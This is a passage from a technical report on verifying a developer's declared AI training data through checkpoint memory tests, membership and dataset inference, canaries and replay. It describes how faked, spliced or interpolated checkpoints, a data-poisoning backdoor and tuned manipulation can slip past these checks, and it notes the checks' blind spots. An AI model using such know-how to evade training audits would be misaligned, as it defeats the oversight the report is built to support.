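$$\lambda = \frac{\text{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W_i)}{\text{FBQ}(D_v, p, W_i)} \geq \kappa$$

The verifier can compute λ, the largest share of the segment the developer could have skipped, without knowing κ. How useful this limit is depends on *q*. The table gives λ for two hypothetical models with *p* at 10%. Training leaves a clear trace in the first model, where 0.5% of trained examples stay under the cutoff, and a faint one in the second, where 8% do.

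| Share of the segment skipped | λ with a clear trace | λ with a faint trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the data leaves a clear trace in the checkpoint, λ stays close to the true share of data that was skipped. When the trace is faint, even an honest developer gets a λ of 0.80, and the verifier learns only that at least a fifth of the data was probably in the run. A high λ therefore doesn't prove that the developer skipped data. Choi and colleagues use it to mark a segment for replay.

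A small sample is enough when the trace is clear. If each example is 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum input length, a segment of the GPT-2 run holds 480,000 examples, so a 1% sample holds 4,800. In the first imaginary model, about 24 of these would fall under the cutoff after honest training and about 47 if the developer had skipped 5%. Chance alone shifts these counts by only five to seven either way. Choi and colleagues also recommend repeating the calculation with several values of *p*, since a sound result should not depend on the choice.

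The second step is the weak point, because the model will also improve on skipped examples that closely resemble others in the segment, such as near-copies of the same news story. Fewer of the skipped examples will then fall under the cutoff, and λ could be below the true share. The bound is safest when the skipped examples resemble the trained ones no more than the validation examples do.

### Checking the data order against a coin

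The seed rule fixes which examples belong to which segment. To check whether the run followed it, Choi and colleagues compare a segment's declared examples with examples drawn from the whole training set. A comparison with validation examples would not show this, since a run in the wrong order would still have trained on all the declared examples at some point.

At checkpoint *W*ᵢ, the verifier estimates the median delta *z* of the whole training set from a sample. It then draws *n* examples from the data declared for segment *i* and counts how many have a delta above *z*. If the declared order is unrelated to the real one, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median. If the model trained on these examples in that segment, more than half should exceed it. The p-value is the probability that *n* fair coin tosses would give at least as many heads as there were examples above *z*.

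If 55% of the sampled examples are above the median, a segment with 400 examples has 220 above it, compared with an average of 200 by chance. The excess is two standard deviations of 10 each, and a count of at least 220 would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. This is weak evidence, especially when many segments are tested. Even if the declared order were completely false, at least one of eighteen segments would reach this level about 37% of the time. Pooling 400 examples from each of 100 segments gives much stronger evidence. At the same 55% rate, 22,000 examples are above the median, compared with an average of 20,000 by chance. The standard deviation is 100, so the excess is twenty standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10⁸⁰ of occurring by chance. Even if related examples were so correlated that the 40,000 provided only as much evidence as 4,000 independent ones,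 the excess would still be more than six standard deviations.

An excess this large shows beyond doubt that the declared order is related to the real one, but not that it is correct throughout. If only half of the sampled examples were in their declared segments, the share above the median would drop to about 52.5%, which is still ten standard deviations from chance. One fabricated segment among a hundred would barely change the pooled count. A verifier should therefore pool the segments to confirm the order but check λ for each segment separately. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, a segment that fails the order test on a small sample is tested again on a larger one. If it fails again, the verifier investigates further or rejects the transcript.

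### Skipped, spliced and interpolated runs

To test λ, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out and compared the results with full training. They used 1% of the data and 20 random seeds. λ gave a tight bound for honest segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with as little as 5% of the data left out. When half the data was left out, the histogram of deltas had two peaks, one for the examples the model had trained on and one for those it had not.

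They also applied the measures to three Pythia models that EleutherAI had trained, looking at stretches of about nineteen checkpoints near the start, middle and end of the runs. λ gave a tight bound for the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million, so a verifier could not have used it to rule out substantial skipping in that model. By the end of the 70-million-weight run, the deltas of recent and held-out examples overlapped almost completely, whereas the 1-billion-weight model still showed a clear trace of recent examples at its last few checkpoints. In that larger model, the pattern was visible from a sample of just 0.1% of the data.

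For the 1-billion-weight model, they also tried wider gaps between checkpoints. With 5,000 steps to a segment, λ rose, but only to about 0.05, at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2. At roughly 2 million tokens per step, each segment covered about 10 billion tokens. Zuo and colleagues' much smaller model would have lost most of its advantage on the earliest of that data, so how far apart a developer can space its checkpoints probably depends on model size.

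A spliced transcript joins the early checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, leaving out the data used at the start of the second run. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. A checkpoint from a continuous run retains some memory of several earlier segments, and the memory is fainter for older segments. In the spliced transcript, memory of the segments before the join was cut off abruptly. The weights also jumped at the join, which gives the verifier a second reason to examine that point. The verifier can detect the memory cutoff only by testing each checkpoint on earlier segments as well as the latest one, and the cutoff may be barely visible in a small model with a short memory.

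Intermediate checkpoints can be faked without training by interpolation, which means taking weighted averages of two real checkpoints. In another GPT-2 experiment, the first five checkpoints were real and the rest were averages of the fifth and the final one. The averages could be chosen so that the validation loss exactly followed an ordinary training curve. The memory test detected the fake checkpoints with 1% of the data, because they did not show the usual peak on the segments they had supposedly just finished. The same was true of averages of the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. Choi and colleagues suggest that trying to restore the missing pattern would change the weights a lot, which might be noticeable.

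### What the screening costs

At each checkpoint the verifier computes four sets of losses: two on a sample of the segment (before and after training on it), one on the validation sample, and one on a sample of the whole training set. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third of the compute of training on it. If each sample is 1% the size of a segment, the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. This assumes that the verifier uses the same validation and training-set samples at every checkpoint, so their losses at one checkpoint also serve as the "before" values for the next.

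By comparison, replaying a single segment of the GPT-2 run would take 5.6% of the training compute and test only that segment. The 1.3% excludes hashing, any replays that the test triggers, and the testing of more checkpoints around each segment, which the search for splices requires. The percentage could be much lower for very long runs, because the strength of the statistics depends on how many examples the verifier samples, not on what fraction of the data they make up.

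### Larger models and the end of training

Choi and colleagues published these results in 2023, and their largest model had 1 billion weights. No later study appears to have repeated the λ or data-order test at a larger scale. Scher and Thiergart list memory tests at checkpoints, along with replay, as a way to support a transcript, but they report no new measurements.

Researchers did not at first find that training order affects memorization. *Pythia*, the 2023 paper that introduced the models, found that the sequences the finished models could reproduce were spread through the training order much as chance would place them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) did find an influence of training order in the same family of models, and suggests that the results differ because of the measures and statistics used. This seems plausible, since a model's loss on a text can fall slightly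 without the model being able to recite it. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, presents the path from the null result to a finding across several models as an example of good practice, but adds that very basic gaps remain in what is known about memorization.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign of the effect in larger models. It tested whether finished Pythia and OLMo models of 1 to 12 billion weights assigned higher probability to examples from later in training. The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, but over as many as a million short sequences they were highly significant. A published Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights appears to have learned from a different version of its dataset than its documentation states, with a p-value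 of 10⁻⁶⁰. A verifier with consecutive checkpoints should have an easier task, because it can test each segment of the data soon after the model trains on it. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, also shows memory of inserted passages peaking and then decaying, but those passages occurred 256 times each and are a poor guide to text that a run uses once.

A low learning rate is the main threat to the test. Choi and colleagues noticed that memory seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate shrinks. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that Pythia models memorized a new batch more strongly early in training than late. Zuo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, and their model's memory looked the same after 20 billion tokens as after 500 billion. These results suggest that the learning rate matters more than how long the model has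 been training.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer an explanation. They measured how well finished models of 111 million to 3.9 billion weights fitted each batch from their training. The common optimizer AdamW shrinks the existing weights slightly at every step, so the final weights are a kind of moving average of past updates, as in the one-weight model. An update made at a near-zero learning rate adds very little to that average. Bergsma and colleagues apply this to Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3, whose developers tried adding mathematics exercises at the end of training. The trial took about three steps at a near-zero learning rate, and by their calculation the model retained almost nothing of it. A memory test on such a segment could fail even though the developer had declared the data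 truthfully.

Other training choices also affect the results. Bergsma and colleagues found a smaller advantage on past data when models trained on more tokens per weight, so the test is likely to be weaker for models trained for a very long time. They found a larger advantage in models that divide their weights into many "experts" and send each token to only one of them. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that the optimizer it proposes keeps improving a model's loss on a batch for many steps after the batch has passed, whereas under AdamW the loss soon climbs again. The strongest trace may then appear at a later checkpoint than a verifier would expect. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that, in image models, examples seen just before a sudden tenfold cut in the learning rate faded much more slowly than others. Before relying on a threshold for λ, a verifier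 would need to calibrate it on honest runs with a similar model, optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing this test does not prove that the developer trained on the exact data declared. If the developer used lightly edited versions of the declared documents, the model would probably improve on the originals too, and their deltas would rise. The hash commitment does not help detect this substitution. Replaying the segment is a better test for it, provided that the edits shift the weights by more than the tolerance.

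Undeclared data stays out of reach, so a run can get a good λ in every segment and still break an exclusivity claim.

The method can miss small changes for two reasons. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a particular document, and even if it does, the document's delta will usually be within the range of untrained text. Testing every example would solve only the first problem. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot detect small direct modifications to the weights, such as those that could insert a backdoor. Such a modification can change the model's behavior on a few inputs while barely affecting its losses on ordinary training text.

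## Testing the finished model for declared examples

A customer or regulator often has access only to the finished weights or a query interface, not to checkpoints. They can still run membership inference on declared examples, although later training may have weakened any trace those examples left. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented such tests as attacks on privacy, and papers still call them attacks, but a verifier can use the same methods to check a developer's claim.

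When a verifier checks a declaration, a false positive benefits the developer, who gets credit for training on data it skipped. The same error in a copyright dispute would lead to a false accusation that the developer used the data.

### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest test computes the model's loss on an example and calls the example a member of the training data if the loss is below a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of trained examples that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untrained examples that it flags. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the test ranks a random trained example as more likely to be a member than a random untrained one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The true positive rate at a low false positive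 rate, usually 1%, is a better measure of whether results for single documents are reliable.

A test that flags every example with a loss below a fixed threshold would flag easy text, such as a standard software licence, whether or not the run used it. Some methods correct for this by comparing the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, or by looking only at the least likely tokens. A better correction is to subtract the loss under a reference model, trained on similar data without the example. A standard licence has a low loss under both models, so the difference is close to zero.

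The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester trains each one on a random half of a large pool, so that about half of the models include example *x* and the rest do not. It then fits one bell curve to the losses on *x* from the models that included it, and another to the losses from those that did not. If ℓ is the target model's loss on *x*, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

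Suppose the losses average 3.17 for models trained on *x* and 3.20 for models trained without it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. A target loss of 3.15 is below even the average for models trained on *x*, but it is only about 1.5 times as likely if the target trained on *x* as if it did not.

### How little one exposure leaves

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace directly. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's released run used the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it shows what the model would have been like otherwise.

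Across the 4,832 pairs of new documents that the run used once, loss fell by an average of 0.022 more on the inserted document than on its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The effect is real, since loss fell more on the inserted document in 85.4% of pairs. However, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.031 across pairs, which is larger than the average effect.

The size of the corpus explains part of this, because each example contributes to one update among many thousands. Repetition in the corpus adds to the problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may share much of its wording with texts inside, while a lightly edited training text no longer matches the original. In such cases, it's unclear whether the text should count as part of the training data.

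### Error rates since 2024

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing on the Pythia models. Those attacks did not use large sets of reference models, so the result left open whether the attacks were too weak or training had left no trace to detect.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights to test attacks such as LiRA. With 128 reference models, LiRA reached AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70 on models that had gone through their data once. This was clearly better than guessing, but of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores for a model with 140 million weights, 287 were not in the training data. The attack worked better on repeated data, with the AUC rising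 from 0.62 to 0.74 when a smaller model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Two studies from 2026 also tested attacks that need less computation. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text used before a checkpoint with text used after it in a shuffled training order, which guarantees that the two sets are alike. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) was somewhat more successful with 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, but the leading method among those needing no labelled examples scored only 0.59 on ordinary pretraining data. Curated mathematics exercises were much easier to detect and raised the average.

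Training examples are easier to detect in fine-tuned models, because the fine-tuning set is small and the tester can often use the original model as a reference. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) detected about two thirds of the training examples at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model and text | What the test compares the model with | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | Source |
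|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights, pretraining text | Nothing (loss threshold) | 0.51 | 0.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights, documents used once | Nothing (best of several scores) | 0.57 | 1.6% at most | Banaei and colleagues |
| The same | A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 3.7% | Banaei and colleagues |
| The same | The run without the inserted documents | 0.77 | 3.8% | Banaei and colleagues |
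| The same, allowing for noise within each document | The run without the inserted documents | 0.78 | 8.8% | Banaei and colleagues |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | The model before fine-tuning | 0.98 | 66.3% | Ilić and colleagues |

If a developer declares 1,000 documents but trains on only 500 of them, a test with a 3.8% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 19 used documents and 5 unused ones, so a flag is right 79% of the time. The test leaves 481 used documents and 495 unused ones unflagged. An unflagged document is therefore almost as likely to have been used as not, and a verifier can't use the lack of a flag to show that the developer skipped it.

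Some kinds of text are easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short question-and-answer posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The test also detected 79% of papers that the run used eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

### When the comparison texts differ

All these false positive rates depend on the comparison texts resembling the declared ones. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training examples and articles from after 2023 as non-training examples. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the two sets. It identified 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best attack on the benchmark. The classifier had no access to a language model and had only learned to tell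 old articles from new ones. An attack that scores well on such data may be doing the same. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42.

Differences in topic distort the test even with an excellent reference model. In Banaei and colleagues' run, most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model also improved on papers it had never trained on. These unseen papers gained 0.042 on average, nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. A tester who compared papers with unrelated text would mainly have measured the effect of training on other papers.

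The hardest examples to classify are those that closely resemble a training example but were not themselves used in training. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag these neighbours of the examples they identify correctly. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result in court, where the accused company could discredit the result just by showing how the attack performs on the neighbours.

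### Can membership inference prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better comparison texts cannot fix the method. A test result is convincing only if it would be rare for a model that had not trained on the example. Measuring that rate would require training many such models by the same process and counting how often the test flags them. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the training runs anyway.

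Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by counting how often it flags other, untrained texts under the one model they have. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that this estimate can be completely different from the rate for a particular text *x*. Say that a model trained without *x* has a loss of either 0 or 1 on *x*, with equal probability, and always has a loss of 1 on every other untrained text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 then has a false positive rate of 50% for *x*, but the rate measured on the other texts is zero.

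Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts has a further problem, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews and fan pages.

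Their way out is to create the randomness in advance. If someone draws *x* at random from a set 𝒳 and the model does not depend on the draw, the test can rank every member of 𝒳 by its loss under the model and reject chance only if *x* is among the top *k*. For any given model, at most *k* members of the set can hold those places, so

$$\text{false positive rate} \leq \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Testing a finished model for declared examples doesn't require retraining it. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and a verifier concludes that the model was trained on the article if the model ranks that number among the ten million most probable of the billion possible ones. The false positive rate of this test is at most 1%.

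The argument seems right for an outsider facing an uncooperative company, the case Zhang and colleagues consider. It is weaker when a developer wants to prove its own declaration, because the developer and the verifier can arrange a random draw before training starts.

### Pooling many examples

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs as follows:

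1. The tester takes a sample of the declared data and a held-out set from the same distribution.
2. It computes several membership scores for every example in both sets.
3. On one part of the examples, it learns how to combine the scores into one.
4. On the remaining examples, it tests whether the declared data has a higher average combined score than the held-out data.

A small p-value is evidence that the run used at least some of the collection. A large one is inconclusive.

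Averaging works because the noise in individual documents cancels out while the small common effect remains. Let *d* be the average difference within matched pairs divided by its standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{d^2} = \frac{6.2}{d^2}$$

pairs. Banaei and colleagues measured *d* = 0.71 with the run without insertions as the reference, which gives 13 pairs. A reference trained in a different order required 14. The published checkpoint from before the final stage, which anyone can download, required 87. These are small numbers compared with any real dataset.

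If the run used only half of the sample, *d* falls by about half and the tester needs roughly four times as many pairs. With thousands of pairs, the p-value would still be tiny. Dataset inference is therefore much better at showing that a run used some of the declared data than that it used all of it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that needs only queries to the model, and excludes cases where the run used fewer than half of the samples.

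The usual difficulty is finding a suitable held-out set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows a false positive caused by a mismatched held-out set of blog posts, and proposes using machine-written text instead. The tester cuts each document in two and compares the real endings with generated ones. Unless the test corrects for it, any difference between human and machine writing could then look like a sign of training. A verifier working with a cooperative developer can avoid this by using Choi and colleagues' seed rule. The rule makes the validation set a random draw from the committed data, so it differs from the training examples only by chance.

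### Canaries and watermarks

A canary is a randomly chosen example that somebody places in the training data in order to test for it later. A verifier could proceed like this:

1. It produces 40 pairs of short texts, both members of a pair by the same random procedure.
2. For each pair, it tosses a coin to decide which text goes into the dataset, and keeps the other secret.
3. The developer commits to the dataset, canaries included, and trains.
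4. The verifier computes the finished model's loss on both texts in each pair and guesses that the one with the lower loss was in the dataset.

If the model did not train on the canaries or anything derived from them, each guess is a fair coin toss. Suppose the verifier gets 32 of 40 right. The probability of doing at least this well by luck is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{j=32}^{40}\binom{40}{j} = \frac{100{,}146{,}724}{1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776} \approx 0.00009$$

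or about 1 in 11,000. No assumption about the model or the other data enters the calculation.

The result rules out a run that ignored the canaries, but it is less informative about a run that used only some of them. If honest runs give 85% correct guesses, they would average 34 correct. A run that skipped half of the canaries would average 27 and would still reach 32 about 5% of the time. To tell these runs apart more reliably, a verifier needs more pairs, as well as honest runs to calibrate the 85% figure.

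Canaries are evidence about the rest of the dataset only if the developer cannot tell them apart from it. A developer that recognizes them could treat them differently, and the 32 correct guesses would then show only that it trained on 40 short texts. An honest developer could also fail the test, because ordinary filters remove text that looks like gibberish. Random strings are poor representatives of ordinary documents, though hiding them in a web page, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, suits a publisher who wants to show that someone collected the page.

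Unpublished documents from the same sources as the rest of the training data would be much harder to spot as canaries, but they leave fainter traces in the model. Using the published checkpoint as a reference, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60, which means that their test ranks a random pair of one used and one unused document correctly 60% of the time. With 40 pairs, that would be 24 correct guesses, and random guessing would do at least as well 13% of the time. A reasonable chance of a significant result would require about 150 pairs. Inserting each document several times would strengthen the trace but also make the canaries easier to find and less like documents that the run uses once.

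A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme in which a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the data owner favours green words when producing the text. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words slightly more often, which the owner can detect by counting them in the output. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. *LexiMark* (2025) instead replaces selected words in existing text, and needed as few as six records per group for a p-value below 0.05 on a fine-tuned model. Watermarks have to be in place before training, and Sharma (2026) notes in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* that others can remove them.

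Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, in which the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage. This rarely works for text that a run used once. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of their 713 correctly identified examples would take about 230,000 attempts to extract.

### Correlation with the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a finished model comes from a particular training run by using the random order in which the run's examples were shuffled. The tester samples examples from the declared order and records each one's position and its log-likelihood under the model (the loss with the sign reversed). Some examples are harder to predict than others, so the tester corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, which cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. The test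 statistic is the rank correlation ρ between the corrected log-likelihood and position. The effect of earlier examples fades during training, so ρ should be positive if the model came from that run.

If the model has nothing to do with the declared run, every order is equally likely and

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

follows a known distribution. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, *t* is about 1, which means nothing. With a million examples it is about 10, and the p-value is below 10⁻²². The false positive rate is exact as long as the order was random and the developer fixed it before training, which a seed derived from the dataset is meant to ensure.

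Later training weakens the correlation but often does not remove it. The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia models. After another 544 billion tokens of training, it also linked an OLMo model to the order of its first pass through the data. A developer that wants to keep most of its data secret could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

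A significant correlation is good evidence that the declared run, or a large part of it, produced the model. Since the test pools the whole run, it can't show that every declared segment took place.

### What a verifier with checkpoints gains

A verifier who holds checkpoints gains little by repeating these tests of use on the final weights, because the checkpoint tests measure the trace while it is several times stronger. Banaei and colleagues followed their documents through 24 checkpoints. For documents inserted in the first sixth of the run, the average effect was 0.084 at the next checkpoint, and at most 21% of the true peak effect remained by the end.

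Canaries can still be worthwhile because their p-value is exact, whereas the threshold for λ needs calibration on honest runs. A verifier that uses canaries should score each one at the checkpoint after its segment and again at the end.

Final-model tests are most useful when the verifier doubts that the deployed model is the one in the transcript. A developer could show a sound set of checkpoints but serve customers a different model through an interface. Testing the interface for canaries or for the declared order would help to expose this, even if the developer has since fine-tuned the model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the average effect survived the full official fine-tuning. If the verifier has access to the deployed weights and the developer has not fine-tuned the model since the transcript ended, the verifier can compare the weights' hash with the one in the sealed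 record.

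## Replaying segments on the committed data

Replay checks whether training on the declared data leads from one recorded checkpoint to the next. This is a stricter test than a memory test, which measures how well a model fits the declared data. It also requires much more computation, since replaying a step takes about as much as the original step did.

### One replay, step by step

Suppose the verifier has drawn the seventh of the eighteen segments in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which covers steps 6,001 to 7,000. The replay would go as follows:

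1. The developer opens the checkpoints from steps 6,000 and 7,000. The verifier hashes both and compares the hashes with the sealed record, to make sure that the developer did not prepare the checkpoints after the draw.
2. The developer hands over the segment's 1,000 batches, each with 480 examples. The verifier checks that every example belongs to the committed dataset and that the committed order places it at that step.
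3. The verifier restores the full training state from step 6,000.
4. It runs the declared code on the batches in order.
5. It compares the weights it ends up with to the developer's weights from step 7,000.

The second step makes the replay a test of the declared dataset. Without it, a match shows only that some set of batches leads from one checkpoint to the other.

For the third step, Xia and colleagues' checkpoints hold the optimizer state, the random-number state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, and a cursor that marks the next example. The optimizer's running averages matter because they affect the next update. Suppose the one-weight model's optimizer averages the current gradient with its previous average, then subtracts 0.25 times the result from the weight. The weight is 4 and the next example is 6, so the gradient is −4. If the previous average was −8, the new one is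 −6 and the weight moves to 5.5. A verifier that starts with an average of zero gets a new average of −2 and a weight of 4.5, and would accuse an honest developer of using the wrong data.

### The reproduction error

Because processors add numbers in different orders and round as they go, the verifier needs a measure of how far a replay has missed the recorded weights. Choi and colleagues adopt one from research on proof-of-learning, which divides the gap between the two end points by the distance that the segment moved the weights:

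$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

Here *W*ᵢ₋₁ is the starting checkpoint, *W*ᵢ is the recorded end point, and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the end point of the replay. The bars denote Euclidean distance, with one dimension for each weight. A segment counts as reproducible if the error is below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where the probability is over hardware noise.

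In the earlier one-weight example with the undeclared 5, the weight starts at 0, the replay ends at 4 and the recorded weight is 4.5, so the error is 0.5 ÷ 4.25, or about 0.12. An honest run that ended at 4.0001 because of rounding would have an error of 0.000025. A fake checkpoint that repeats the starting weights has an error of 2, because the recorded movement is zero.

Dividing the gap by the movement lets a verifier use one tolerance for segments that move the weights by very different amounts. A gap of 0.01 is negligible if training moved the weights by 100, but suspicious if it moved them by 0.02.

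### When wrong data stands out from noise

Rounding errors are tiny and have no preferred direction, so many of them cancel out. But wrong data changes the gradient itself. If a developer declares web text but 5% of every batch is code, each step pushes the weights slightly towards predicting code. These pushes point in similar directions, so they add up over the segment.

Choi and colleagues replayed segments of their GPT-2 model's training to which they had secretly added data, and compared the resulting distances with those between honest reruns of the declared data. Even 5% of added program code was detectable. They did not replay segments with data removed, but inferred from the result with 50% added text that leaving data out would also visibly change the weights. This inference is reasonable for large subtractions, but it does not show how small a subtraction a replay could detect.

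Wrong data can also have too small an effect to detect. Swapping one document in the GPT-2 segment would change one of 480,000 examples, and so only one of the 480 gradients averaged at a single step. Lightly editing the document instead would change that gradient only slightly. Either difference could easily be smaller than the gap between two honest runs.

Longer segments do not necessarily help, since noise also grows during a replay. A rounding difference at one step slightly changes the weights, which slightly changes the gradient at the next step, and so on. The verifier has to accept the largest gap that honest training is likely to produce over the whole segment, so anything smaller can go unnoticed.

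### Calibrating the tolerance

Nguyen and colleagues show that the result of a replay check depends heavily on the tolerance. In their SciCheck framework, the scientist commits to the following for each 50-step segment: the weights, optimizer state and image-augmentation state at the start, the list of batches, and the weights at the end. The verifier replays ten randomly chosen segments on the dataset the scientist declared in advance. Their error formula divides only by the distance the weights moved in the replay, so a checkpoint that repeats the starting weights has an error of 1 instead of 2.

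The verifier sets the tolerance by training its own model, replaying parts of that run, and multiplying the largest error by ten. This worked well for two of the three kinds of network tested. For the third, a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because the image-processing operations give different results each time they run on a GPU. At a tolerance of 0.84, the verifier accepts a recorded end point that differs from the replayed one by up to 84% of the distance the replay covered.

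One of the fabricated runs passed because the verifier's tolerance was too loose. The scientist had stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment and filled in the rest, but the replay error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65. Even with loose tolerances, replay wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of the image classifier.

In the experiment closest to a false data claim, the scientist declared a clean dataset but trained on a version with 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped (or, for a model that reconstructs images, with inverted pixels). Replay on the clean data rejected all 405 of these runs. The corruption was spread over the whole dataset, so every segment contained some of it and any draw of segments would expose it. Nguyen and colleagues expect that training on data from outside the declared set would fail in the same way, but they did not test this. Little can be inferred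 from this result about the noise in large language models, because the models tested were so small.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A single distance can hide a concentrated change. If 10,000 weights each differ by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if one weight differs by 0.1 and the rest match. A rule based only on this distance can't distinguish the first pattern, which looks like noise, from the second, which looks like tampering.

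*OVIG* proposes a more detailed comparison. After replaying a segment, the verifier takes one batch and computes its gradient twice, once at the replayed weights and once at the developer's recorded weights. It then finds the absolute and relative differences between the two gradients for each trainable weight, and computes 23 percentiles of each kind of difference. It rejects the segment if any percentile exceeds its limit. The limits come from replaying honest training on ten GPU models from two manufacturers, and the verifier then triples them as a safety margin.

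At the shortest replay length, a single step, this rule detects even very small changes to the data. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, when the provider left out one tenth of a batch, the differences exceeded the tripled limits by an average factor of about 39,000. When the provider changed a single input token, the factor was about 700. The rule rejected every altered segment and no honest one, including in replays of up to 4,000 steps. These results come from fine-tuning only a small part of the model, so they may not carry over to pretraining.

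In a harder test, the provider knew the acceptance rule and tried to make the model give chosen wrong answers by pushing the training as strongly as the rule allowed. *OVIG* compares its own rule with one based on the distance between end points, with the tolerance set to the largest distance seen in honest replays. The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded.

| Model and acceptance rule | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
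|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, distance | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| BERT (an older language model), distance | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| ResNet (an image classifier), distance | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, gradient profile | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The distance rule gets weaker as replays get longer, because honest runs drift further apart and the tolerance has to grow with them. But developers have a strong reason to prefer long segments, which require storing fewer checkpoints. For a million-step run that trains 25 million weights, *OVIG* calculates that storing a checkpoint after every step would take about 91 tebibytes (roughly 100 trillion bytes). Storing one every 2,000 steps would take about 46 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

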